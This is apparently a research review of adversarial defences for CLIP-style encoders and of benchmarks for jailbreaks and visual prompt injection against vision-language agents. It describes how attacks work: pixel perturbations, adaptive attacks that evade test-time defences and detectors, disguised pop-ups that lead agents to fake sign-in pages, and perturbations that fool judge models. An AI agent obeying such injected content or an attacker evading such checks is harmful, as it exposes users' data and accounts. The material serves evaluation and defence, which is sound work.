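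FARE's training target is probably part of the problem with typographic attacks. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with a label that reads "dog", and the original CLIP places it near the sentence about dogs. FARE's loss rewards the new encoder for reproducing that mistaken vector. TeCoA trains towards the true category, so it could in principle teach an encoder to ignore misleading labels, but few ImageNet photographs contain any. These predictions follow from the two loss formulas, and nobody seems to have tested them. A test would compare FARE, TeCoA and ordinary CLIP on the same photographs with and without a misleading label.

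Whether an attack uses pixels or text does not always indicate how much it differs from the training attacks. SafeMLLM trained on free vectors instead of images or text, yet it stopped jailbreaks of both kinds. The vectors were not limited in size, so they may have covered most of what an image or a text could do to the language model, and the correct response to every attack was the same refusal. By contrast, training GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's prompt injections barely helped it against those in Gray Swan's set, which were of the same general kind but came from attackers with different ideas.

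## What robustness training costs and how cheaper defences compare

Adversarial training takes extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat. Several research groups try to avoid both drawbacks by leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and processing each picture when the model receives it. Their methods often score higher than short adversarial fine-tuning against attackers who ignore this processing, but most of the gain disappears when attackers take it into account.

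### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the two goals can conflict, using an artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh later adapted. Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and 400 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 400 has a mean of 40 times the label and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign matches about 98% of the time.

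A developer who cares only about clean accuracy would use the sum. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the sum's mean from 40 to −40, which leaves the sum right only 2% of the time. The same attacker cannot turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Choosing this robust classifier lowers clean accuracy by about three points.

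Combining the features does not remove the conflict. After the attack, an example with label +1 and a strong feature of +1 looks exactly like an ordinary example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it has to be right on at least four fifths of the rare examples whose strong feature is wrong, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%.

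Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the balance adjustable. They divided a classifier's errors under attack into pictures it gets wrong anyway and pictures it gets right until an attacker pushes them across the boundary between categories. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

L = −log p(y | x) + β · max KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | z) ), over all z within ε of x.

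KL is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose there are two categories, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture x and 0.6 on the attacked picture z. The first term, which measures error on the clean picture, is then 0.11, and the KL is 0.23. The first term makes up about a third of the loss when β = 1, but only 7% when β = 6. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

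### Whether more data shrinks the conflict

The theorem applies where a permitted attack can reverse the most useful cues. Photographs may be different, since people recognise a picture just as easily after pixel changes of 4/255. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore be possible for most photographs, and the practical problem is how much data and capacity a network needs to achieve both.

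Results in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* suggest that narrow training data cause much of the loss in clean accuracy. The paper fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, and measured clean accuracy on that dataset and 16 others.

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 61.5% |
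| Ordinary pictures | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| TeCoA, attacks at 1/255 | 70.9% | 40.3% |
| TeCoA, attacks at 4/255 | 63.8% | 35.6% |

TeCoA at 1/255 had clean accuracy 6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset it was trained on, and 16 points lower on other datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no attacks, also lowered accuracy on other datasets by 6 points compared with the original model, and that loss is unrelated to robustness.

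Training on web-scale data greatly reduced the loss in clean performance. In 2025, LLaVA lost 1.6 points on clean captions with ΔCLIP, compared with 15 with FARE. In the 2026 tests of whole-model training, the second-largest web-trained AdvXL encoder roughly matched ordinary CLIP on clean captions. Neither result shows that robustness no longer conflicts with clean performance, because neither test included a matching ordinary encoder. The AdvXL encoder also did much worse than CLIP on foggy pictures, so some of the loss may be on pictures that standard tests leave out.

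### The computing bill

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass, which computes the answer, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD step adds another pair, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much compute. Three steps take about four times as much, and ten take about eleven times as much. PGD needs the gradient for the picture but not for the weights, so a careful implementation can skip the weights and save roughly a third of each added pair. Three steps then take about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

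Su and Balogh say adversarial fine-tuning takes a prohibitive amount of compute for models like CLIP, which seems exaggerated. FARE goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images twice with ten PGD steps per image, which is equivalent to about 28 million ordinary training passes. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP by going through 400 million image-text pairs 32 times, or 12.8 billion passes. By this count, fine-tuning CLIP with FARE adds about 0.2% to the compute used to train it.

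Web-scale adversarial training takes much more compute, and developers make it feasible by starting with small pictures, since the compute for a pass is roughly proportional to the number of pixels. ΔCLIP's first stage uses pictures 112 pixels wide, which have a quarter of the pixels of pictures 224 pixels wide. Two attack steps triple the compute, so each training step takes three quarters as much as an ordinary step at 224 pixels. By the same calculation, a training step takes as much compute as 4 ordinary steps in the second stage and about 11 in the last, which uses larger pictures and four attack steps. The saving therefore depends on doing most of the training in the first stage, and AdvXL saves compute the same way. Once a group publishes the weights, other developers can use the encoder without repeating this training.

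### How a test-time counterattack works

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) divides the defences used after training into those that adapt part of the model to each picture and those that change only the picture or its vector. The test-time counterattack (TTC) from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* changes only the picture.

When a picture x arrives, the program adds random noise n of up to 4/255 and measures how far the encoder's vector moves relative to its length:

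τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.

Weak noise moves the vectors of attacked pictures less than those of clean ones, apparently because PGD leaves a picture where small random changes have little effect. If τ is at least 0.2, the program treats the picture as clean and classifies it with the noise still added. If τ is lower, it uses PGD to look for

δ* = arg max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 4/255.

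FARE uses the same search to create its training attacks, but this defence starts the search from a picture that someone may already have attacked. It then averages the changes from each step, giving later steps more weight. With two steps, the random starting noise gets 1.6% of the weight, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%. The defence adds this average change to the picture, and CLIP classifies the result.

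The program has no access to the correct label, so it can only move the vector away from where the attacker left it. This often brings the vector closer to the right category, though Su and Balogh point out that it need not. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, average accuracy on the 16 datasets rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%.

Stronger attacks require more counterattack steps, which do more damage to clean pictures that the threshold fails to exclude. With the five steps used against attacks at 4/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. Deployers rarely know an attack's strength in advance, and the paper recommends at most three steps when they don't.

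*Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, introduces DOC, a refinement of TTC. At each step, DOC adds a random direction at right angles to the gradient and keeps part of the previous direction, so that the search covers more possibilities. In a test of DOC's components, these changes raised accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 31.8%. DOC also replaces TTC's threshold with a gradual weight, which alone raised clean accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2%.

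The table gives averages over the 16 datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255. The figures for random noise and averaged views come from the TTC experiments, and the rest from the DOC experiments.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 61.5% | 0.1% |
| Random noise | 61.6% | 0.1% |
| Average over nine flipped or cropped views | 61.8% | 7.8% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 35.6% | 10.2% |
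| FARE (4/255) | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| TTC | 55.6% | 21.2% |
| DOC | 58.3% | 31.0% |

DOC's margin under stronger attacks is unclear, because the paper reports 17.1% under AutoAttack in one place and 25.9% in another.

The table makes adversarial training look worse than it is. Both papers fine-tuned their encoders on Tiny ImageNet, whereas *Robust CLIP* used ImageNet and a larger encoder and reported 61.1% clean accuracy and 32.4% under a stronger attack at 4/255. The FARE version in these tests also gained 13 points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which is odd for a method that uses no labels and trains the encoder to reproduce CLIP's original vectors. The tests also gave attackers of TeCoA and FARE the hardened encoders' weights, and so full knowledge of the defence, while attackers of TTC had CLIP's weights but knew nothing about the counterattack.

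### Prompt tuning, noise and purification

*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the category sentence to each picture. It makes 64 altered views of the picture and keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently. It then adjusts the vectors for the words "a photo of a" in one training step to make CLIP more confident about each of these views separately. It averages the predictions for all the views, giving more weight to those whose vectors lie close to their neighbours. An attacked original usually lies far from its altered copies, so it gets almost no weight.

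R-TPT averaged 61.1% accuracy on clean images across eight datasets, compared with 61.4% for CLIP. Under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, R-TPT averaged 41.2% and CLIP 3.0%. Both averages under attack are slightly too high, because every method's reported accuracy on the aircraft dataset is the same with and without the attack. Even if R-TPT got every attacked aircraft image wrong, its average would still be 38.3%.

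Prompt tuning contributes little to the method's robustness. In a test on another version of CLIP with perturbations of up to 1/255, tuning without averaging the views gave 3.6% accuracy under attack, simple averaging without tuning gave 41.3%, and the full method gave 45.8%.

Adding random noise to a picture once does almost nothing, as the table shows, but noise can reveal where the attacker moved the vector. AOM averages the vectors of several noisy copies, then moves the original vector towards and past that average. Purification tries to remove the attack from the picture or its vector. COLA, for example, maps the vector into the space covered by the category sentences. In Fu and Zhang's results at 1/255, AOM's mean accuracy over nine datasets is 56.7% on clean pictures and 34.7% under attack, compared with 62.0% and 46.2% for COLA and 59.6% and 2.4% for the original CLIP.

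Other papers report even higher scores. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets the amount of noise separately for each picture and reports 56.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a 1.1-point drop in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports 65.9% clean accuracy and 60.7% under attack.

Many of these defences work well only against attacks of the strength they were set up for. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) found that TTC's accuracy on Caltech101, a set of pictures of common objects, fell from 78.8% under a one-step attack at 1/255 to 26.3% under a 100-step attack at 4/255. *TTP* (2025) reports an average accuracy of only 6.8% for TTC under a strong attack.

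*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating how much correction each picture needs. It adds weak and strong noise to the picture and compares how far each moves the picture's vector. The vectors of attacked pictures move unusually little under weak noise but a long way under strong noise, and the increase tends to be larger for stronger attacks. Average accuracy stays near 60% at attack strengths from 1/255 to 16/255. However, the PGD attacks used in the tests target plain CLIP and don't account for the correction.

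### Attackers who know the defence

A tester should be suspicious when accuracy holds steady while the allowed perturbation grows sixteenfold. With Su and Balogh's defence, ATAC, accuracy rose under a larger attack. It averaged 88.7% when ordinary PGD could change each colour value by up to half its range, because the larger attack left a clearer trace for the defence to reverse. When PGD aimed for a particular wrong category with changes limited to 4/255, which leaves less of a trace, accuracy was 35.4%.

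Su and Balogh designed attacks specifically against ATAC and TTC that removed nearly all the protection of both and took only about 0.65 and 0.15 seconds per picture, respectively. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* had outlined such an attack, in which the attacker includes an approximate counterattack when computing the gradient, but reported no results for it. Neither R-TPT nor DOC seems to have been tested against this kind of attack.

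Defences for older image classifiers had already failed in the same way. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine methods against an attacker with full knowledge of each. The table shows five of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Hedge Defense makes a counterattack based on all the categories, and Anti-adversary changes the picture to increase the classifier's confidence.

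| Defence | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy when retested | Same network without the defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Purification, generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Purification, self-supervised | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Purification, auxiliary network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |

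Four of the nine defences made an already robust network easier to attack. Purification with a generative model still made an undefended network more robust, but adversarially trained networks were much more robust and needed no extra computation at inference.

The gains are therefore most likely to hold against attackers who craft images using public CLIP and do not adapt them to the product. Sheng and colleagues consider this the realistic case, because an outsider usually does not know which defence a company has installed. That assumption is reasonable for casual attackers and for images already in circulation, but less safe against someone who can test images on the product or who guesses that it uses a published method.

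### What a deployer would have to weigh

The evidence favours a hardened encoder if the weights are public or the product is worth a determined attack, because hardened encoders have been tested against attackers with full knowledge. If a company cannot replace the encoder, or attacks are likely to be crude, a defence at use time costs little to add and preserves most of the encoder's clean accuracy. The company should still measure the loss on its own images, because a small average loss can include an accuracy drop as large as TTC's on ImageNet.

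A use-time defence adds computation for every picture, so the total depends on how many pictures a company processes. Su and Balogh timed 1,000 pictures on one processor at 3.6 seconds for plain CLIP, 20.7 for TTC and 916 for R-TPT. At a million pictures a day, CLIP would need one processor for an hour, TTC would need one for nearly six hours, and R-TPT would need almost eleven running all day. Sheng and colleagues report a faster 0.58 seconds per picture for R-TPT. Using 16 views instead of 64 reduced this to 0.20 seconds and lowered accuracy under attack by one point. They compare R-TPT with adversarial prompt tuning, which learns a sentence from a few labelled examples in 208 seconds. R-TPT uses more time than that after about 360 pictures, although the 208 seconds apparently exclude the earlier hardening of the encoder.

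The task also limits the choice of defence, because R-TPT and COLA need a list of categories, which a model that answers open questions does not have. TTC needs only the image encoder, so a developer could try it in LLaVA. LLaVA's language model is more than 20 times as large as its encoder, so the extra encoder passes would add perhaps a fifth to the computation needed to process a picture.

A company can also combine the two approaches. Adding TTC to FARE raised accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 51.0% to 49.9%. The attacker in this test again did not know about the counterattack. An attacker who defeated it would still have to fool a hardened encoder, but the company should check that adding TTC does not weaken the encoder, as the four defences that Croce and colleagues retested did.

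A company that rents a closed model has less choice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have said whether they adversarially train their production image encoders against pixel changes. Their published accounts of attacks and retraining concern instructions and harmful requests. A customer who needs to know has to test the product with altered images and measure the errors.

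## Whether benchmarks of generated attacks measure robustness in use

Most customers cannot attack a model thoroughly themselves, so they rely on published benchmarks, which run the same attacks, or the same attack program, on many models. A high attack success rate on a benchmark is good evidence that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a defence may have learned to recognise only that benchmark's attacks, or an agent may lack the skill to finish the harmful task.

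### From AutoAttack to attacks written by models

To build a benchmark, researchers choose a threat, such as small pixel changes or malicious instructions on a web page, and generate attacks of that kind. They usually filter these attacks, for instance to remove those that never work. They then decide what counts as a failure and measure how often each model fails. Each of these choices can change the score.

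AutoAttack settled several of them for pixel attacks on image classifiers. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Its four attacks use the same settings for every classifier, so researchers who propose a defence cannot tune the test badly, by accident or otherwise. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD with different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Square Attack changes square regions at random and uses no gradients, so it can expose some defences that mask theirs. A classifier gets credit for a picture only if it withstands all four:

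robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ C(a, i),

where C(a, i) is 1 if the classifier gets picture i right under attack a, and 0 if it does not.

RobustBench, a website that Croce and others launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack to rank defences. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and under the strongest known attack. The second figure is necessary because a standard attack can miss a weakness, as AutoAttack did with Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

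Standardised tests made results from different papers comparable. Captioning studies lack such a standard, and *Sim-CLIP* and *Robust CLIP* report widely different scores for FARE under attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still used AutoAttack, running it on 1,024 pictures per model and citing its fixed settings and the variety of its attacks.

Jailbreaks have no set limit on pixel changes and no standard search method, so some researchers use vision-language models to write them. Wang, Li and colleagues built VLJailbreakBench this way in *IDEATOR* (ICCV 2025). They asked Google's Gemini for 20 harmful requests in each of 46 categories, and two other models removed the few harmless ones, leaving 916. For each request, an attacking model wrote a prompt and an image description, and an image generator produced the image. The attacking model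 then used the target model's reply to write a new attempt.

Wang and colleagues used MiniGPT-4 to generate attacks on LLaVA for the easier part of the benchmark, and Gemini to generate attacks on GPT-4o mini for the harder part, with three lines of attack per request and three rounds for each. They kept one successful attack per request for the easier part and three for the harder part, about 3,650 in all. Success rates on the harder part ranged from 19.7% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.2% against GPT-4o mini, with 46.3% against GPT-4o.

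The filter explains some of this ranking. The researchers chose the harder attacks because those attacks had succeeded against GPT-4o mini, so the other models' rates measure how well the attacks transfer. A program that attacked Claude directly would probably have succeeded more often. Even GPT-4o mini resisted more than a quarter of the attacks when it received them again. Its answers vary from one run to the next, the judge may have been stricter the second time, and some requests may not have had three successful attacks to keep.

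Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking helped to refine the attacks, judged the replies and was also one of the models tested, with the second-highest rate, 71.4%. Any flaw in its judgements affects every model's score, including its own.

The benchmark gives each attack one try. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, which Wang and colleagues checked by hand, the attack program succeeded on 45% of requests with one try and on 94% with up to 21. The model complied with 35% of the requests without any attack. The same program's result could therefore be reported as a 94% success rate or a gain of ten percentage points, depending on the number of tries and whether the baseline is subtracted.

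### Open instructions in VPI-Bench

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested agents that act for a user. They built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and wrote 306 test cases with malicious instructions in pop-ups, chat messages or emails. The instructions are easy to see and state the harmful task openly. One instruction is to find a file with bank details and use it to fill in a form.

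The benchmark covers two kinds of agent. Browser-use agents work only in web pages and receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. Computer-use agents control the whole machine, and those tested worked from screenshots. For each run, three language models vote on whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. The table gives completion rates for three of the eight agents.

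| Site | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | GPT-5, browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% | 84.2% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% | 50.0% |

Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates for computer use to Anthropic's training against injections and to an extra layer of protection in its computer-use software. But with Sonnet 3.7, the rate for computer use is no lower on email and is higher on Messenger. The two kinds of agent also faced different malicious tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the protection from the effect of task difficulty.

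The user's request also strongly affects the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. The published email rate of 56.7% is the average of these two figures. A benchmark with a larger share of summary requests would have made the same agent look much safer, and nobody knows which mix is closest to what people ask of their agents.

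### Disguised instructions in AdaptiveVPI

Real attackers have little reason to reveal their goals. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built the AdaptiveVPI benchmark from ordinary-looking pop-ups. One asks the agent to verify that it is human, and another says that the user's session has expired. The button leads to an address that the attacker controls, which appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

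The benchmark combines six pop-ups, ten websites and three harmful outcomes: downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in page and granting a permission. That makes 180 pages for each kind of agent, or 360 in all. The user's request is always harmless, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television on Walmart's site.

Zhang and colleagues measure success at three levels. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page, and engagement means it clicks or types there. Compromise means it takes the final step, such as typing into the sign-in form or requesting the file, before any defence raises an alarm. A program determines which levels were reached from page addresses, the agent's actions and the site's logs, so no model has to judge the result.

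The levels help show why an attack failed. With no defence, the browser agent reached the attacker's page in every run that included one, but in 15.3% of those runs it did nothing there. A researcher who recorded only the final outcome might attribute these failures to a defence.

The fixed pages form a static attack set. For the adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the pop-up's title, text and button label and chooses between a few backgrounds. It has access to the defence's design and to the defence's feedback after each try, but not to its weights. It gets at most ten rounds per page, counting the original page as the first. The researchers then run the chosen page three more times, which keeps one lucky success from inflating the rate. The agent and the attacker both use Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

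Average compromise rates under the adaptive attack were 91.99% across 11 defences for the browser agent and 91.87% across 10 defences for the computer agent. On the fixed pages, the averages were about 81% and 78%. The table shows compromise rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed pages | Browser agent, adapted pages | Computer agent, fixed pages | Computer agent, adapted pages |
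|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not reported | 92.0% | not reported |
| WARD (2 billion weights), which checks each page | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which checks each screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense, which adds examples to the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Warning prompt from VPI-Bench | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

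SnapGuard's apparent strength on the fixed pages was mostly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which was triggered by plain borders around the browser agent's pages. Because these alarms did not depend on the deception itself, a page with a different appearance could avoid detection. DeAction remained more effective for the browser agent, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

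The adaptive search evidently made the pop-ups more persuasive, as well as helping them evade defences. Three detectors raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so there was nothing to evade, yet the adaptive search still raised the browser agent's compromise rate from 89.3% to between 94% and 96%. Testing the adaptive attack with no defence would have shown how much of the increase against the other defences had the same cause.

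But adaptation was not the main problem for most defences. Zhang and colleagues also ran VPI-Bench's pop-ups on their browser agent, and WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut the rate of attempted attacks from 98.8% to zero. Yet WARD let through 87.0% of AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, even though nobody had adapted them to it and its own training had included an adaptive attacker. Testing on VPI-Bench alone would have missed this weakness, because WARD had learned to spot openly malicious instructions, not polite requests to sign in.

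The same experiment shows that an agent can look safe because it lacks the skill to complete an attack. On VPI-Bench's pop-ups, the undefended browser agent attempted 98.8% of the malicious tasks but completed only 35.1%. It completed 59 of 63 runs that required uploading a file, but only 1 of 108 that also required deleting or editing a file in Google Drive. A more capable agent that attempted malicious tasks just as often would do more harm.

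AdaptiveVPI's average of about 92% is still a poor estimate of how often leading commercial agents fail. Zhang and colleagues tested a small agent, not the browser agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also define compromise broadly, counting any text typed into the false sign-in page even if the agent gives away no password. However, they limited the search to only ten rounds, and a longer one would probably find more successful pages.

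The adapted pages work on other open models. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had compromised the original agent in at least two of three runs and, without further search, showed them to agents based on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average compromise rates were between 84% and 95%.

### Training a detector on the benchmark

A natural response to such results is to train on the benchmark's attacks. Zhang and colleagues did this by retraining the larger version of WARD on AdaptiveVPI's attack pages. They measured false alarms on similar pop-ups that carried a legitimate notice and no harmful link, and on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench.

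| Measure | Agent | WARD before retraining | WARD after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages | Browser | 87.0% | 0% |
| | Computer | 91.5% | 0% |
| False alarms on AdaptiveVPI's harmless pop-ups | Browser | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| | Computer | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on VPI-Bench's harmless pop-ups | Browser | 0% | 42.1% |
| | Computer | 0% | 45.6% |

The zeros show that WARD can learn these pages, but not how it would handle new attacks, because the test pages were also used in training. Each of the six pop-ups has the same wording on all ten websites, so a detector could reach zero by memorising six short messages or by treating almost any pop-up as an attack. The false alarms suggest that WARD learned something close to the second approach.

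Suppose a browser agent encounters 1,000 harmless pop-ups for every malicious one. At the rates in the table, the retrained detector would interrupt the user about 767 times to stop one attack. Before retraining, it would have raised about 11 false alarms and usually missed the attack. Neither version would be much use against disguised pop-ups.

WARD's original training had included many harmless banners and pop-ups to prevent this problem. The retraining apparently used only attack pages, so adding harmless ones might reduce the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this.

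A better experiment would keep some of the material out of training. Researchers could retrain the detector on the sign-in and verification pop-ups and test it on the permission requests, or train on seven websites and test on the other three. They could then run the ten-round search again on the retrained detector. Zhang and colleagues report neither a test on held-out material nor a repeated search. Repeating the search matters because a fixed set of attacks can make a retrained model look safer than it is, as happened with Gemini 2.5.

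### What counts as success

Attack success rates can also mislead when researchers count any change in a model's answer as a success. Liu and Lao (2026) measured this effect in *VisInject*. They altered photographs and screenshots within a budget of 16/255 to make four small open models produce a chosen phrase, such as an instruction to visit a website. They then compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to the clean picture and one to the attacked version.

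The wording changed substantially in 66.4% of the pairs. BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs and never changed its answer, so the other three models changed theirs almost every time. A language model found content related to the attacker's phrase in only 50 pairs (0.756%) and the exact phrase in two (0.030%). In one of the successes, a model described a screenshot of program code as a web browser and included the attacker's web address.

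The first figure is relevant to a company worried about false captions, and the others to one worried about planted links. But the 0.030% does not mean that planting a phrase is hard. Liu and Lao first optimised an abstract image to produce the phrase, then used a second network to turn it into faint noise for ordinary photographs, and found that this second step often erased the specific words. *Robust CLIP* optimised each picture directly and always made the undefended LLaVA produce the chosen sentence.

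Liu and Lao describe the labeller that checked their judge as human, but it was Claude Opus 4.7. Its labels for the answers agreed well with the judge's, but both models could still make the same mistakes.

Judging errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If r is the true success rate, a the share of successes that the judge misses and b the share of failures that it counts as successes, the reported rate is

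m = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b.

VPI-Bench's three judges agreed with human labels 95% of the time on whether an agent had completed the malicious task. Suppose they miss 5% of completed tasks and wrongly count 5% of uncompleted ones as completed. An agent that completes the malicious task in 90% of trials would then score 86%, which is close to the true rate. An agent that completes it in 2% of trials would score 6.8%, and most of its reported completions would be judging errors. Judges with these error rates can identify a very vulnerable agent but are too inaccurate to compare two agents that are rarely fooled.

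Attackers can also target the judge, a vision-language model that rates pictures for quality or safety. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) used changes of up to 8/255 to raise the average safety score of a set of unsafe pictures from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100. The judge was a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL, and the attack had full access to its weights. In a test of quality ratings, pictures altered using that model also fooled a larger version, whose score on one measure rose from 79.2 to 90.6.

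The attack hardly transferred to GPT-5, where it added less than one point under each of three rating methods. A change that small would rarely affect a decision, though Wang and colleagues call the result a success.

These judges rate pictures, whereas the judges in VPI-Bench read a record of the agent's actions. Researchers can prevent this particular attack by withholding the picture from the judge, because altered pixels then cannot influence it. AdaptiveVPI avoids the problem by using logs. Logs can record clicks and downloads, but they cannot show whether a reply to a harmful request would help someone do harm.

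### Laboratory attacks and commercial models

A benchmark's attacks may also differ from those that a product faces in use. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises this objection to AutoAttack's usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The changes are so strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, and the paper concludes that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But those attacks were not designed to evade detection, and an attacker who knew about a detector would try to evade it. AutoAttack is also more useful for finding weaknesses than for imitating real attackers.

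Attackers will probably use whatever method is easiest, which for a product with secret weights usually means readable text. The demonstrations against Perplexity's Comet and Google's Gemini CLI both used it. In this respect, VPI-Bench and AdaptiveVPI are closer to real use than pixel benchmarks are. But researchers wrote both benchmarks and put an attack on every page, so a company cannot use their success rates alone to predict how many incidents to expect, which also depends on how often its agents encounter an attack.

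Pixel attacks threaten commercial models mainly if they transfer, because most attackers have only open models to build them on. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest negative result, from attacks on more than 40 open models. Each jailbreak image worked against its target model for a wide range of harmful requests, usually within 500 steps. It did little or nothing to other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image built against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

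Attack images transferred only between very similar models. When two models started from identical weights and one received extra training data, an image built on the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model itself. An image built on eight very similar models worked almost as well on a ninth. Images did not transfer between models that differed in whether training had one stage or two.

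Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and later work has found some. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to the usual loss, which rewards an image for making a model produce exact words and so fits the image too closely to that model. An attack with a smoother objective and tighter limits on the image transferred much better. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues report that a single image built on LLaVA-1.6 succeeded in 44.3% of attempts on nine other models, some of them commercial.

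A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness for the same reason as a defence's low score on old attacks, since someone may find a better attack later. The negative result is still useful to developers, because ordinary methods failed despite a serious effort. An image jailbreak that works on an open model should not count as evidence against a commercial one until someone has tried it on that model. Liu and Lao tested their best image on GPT-4o, which detected distortion and read the code correctly, but this was a single test.

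Attacks that only make a model misrecognise a picture transfer more readily than jailbreaks do, as the experiments with disguised identities showed on commercial systems. This is probably because they only have to change the encoder's output, and many encoders learn similar features. A jailbreak also has to steer a particular language model through a long answer, which would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer even between models that shared an encoder.

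### Results by surface and number of attempts

A single success rate can also hide large differences between the settings where a model is used. Anthropic reports adaptive attacks separately for each setting, which it calls a surface. VentureBeat gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. In a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

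If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts. The success rate after 200 attempts was no higher, so some scenarios must have been easy to attack while others resisted almost every attempt. The safeguards evidently blocked many attacks, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in more than half the cases.

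The test may also be small, since 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If there were only 14 scenarios, each success would change the result by about seven percentage points.

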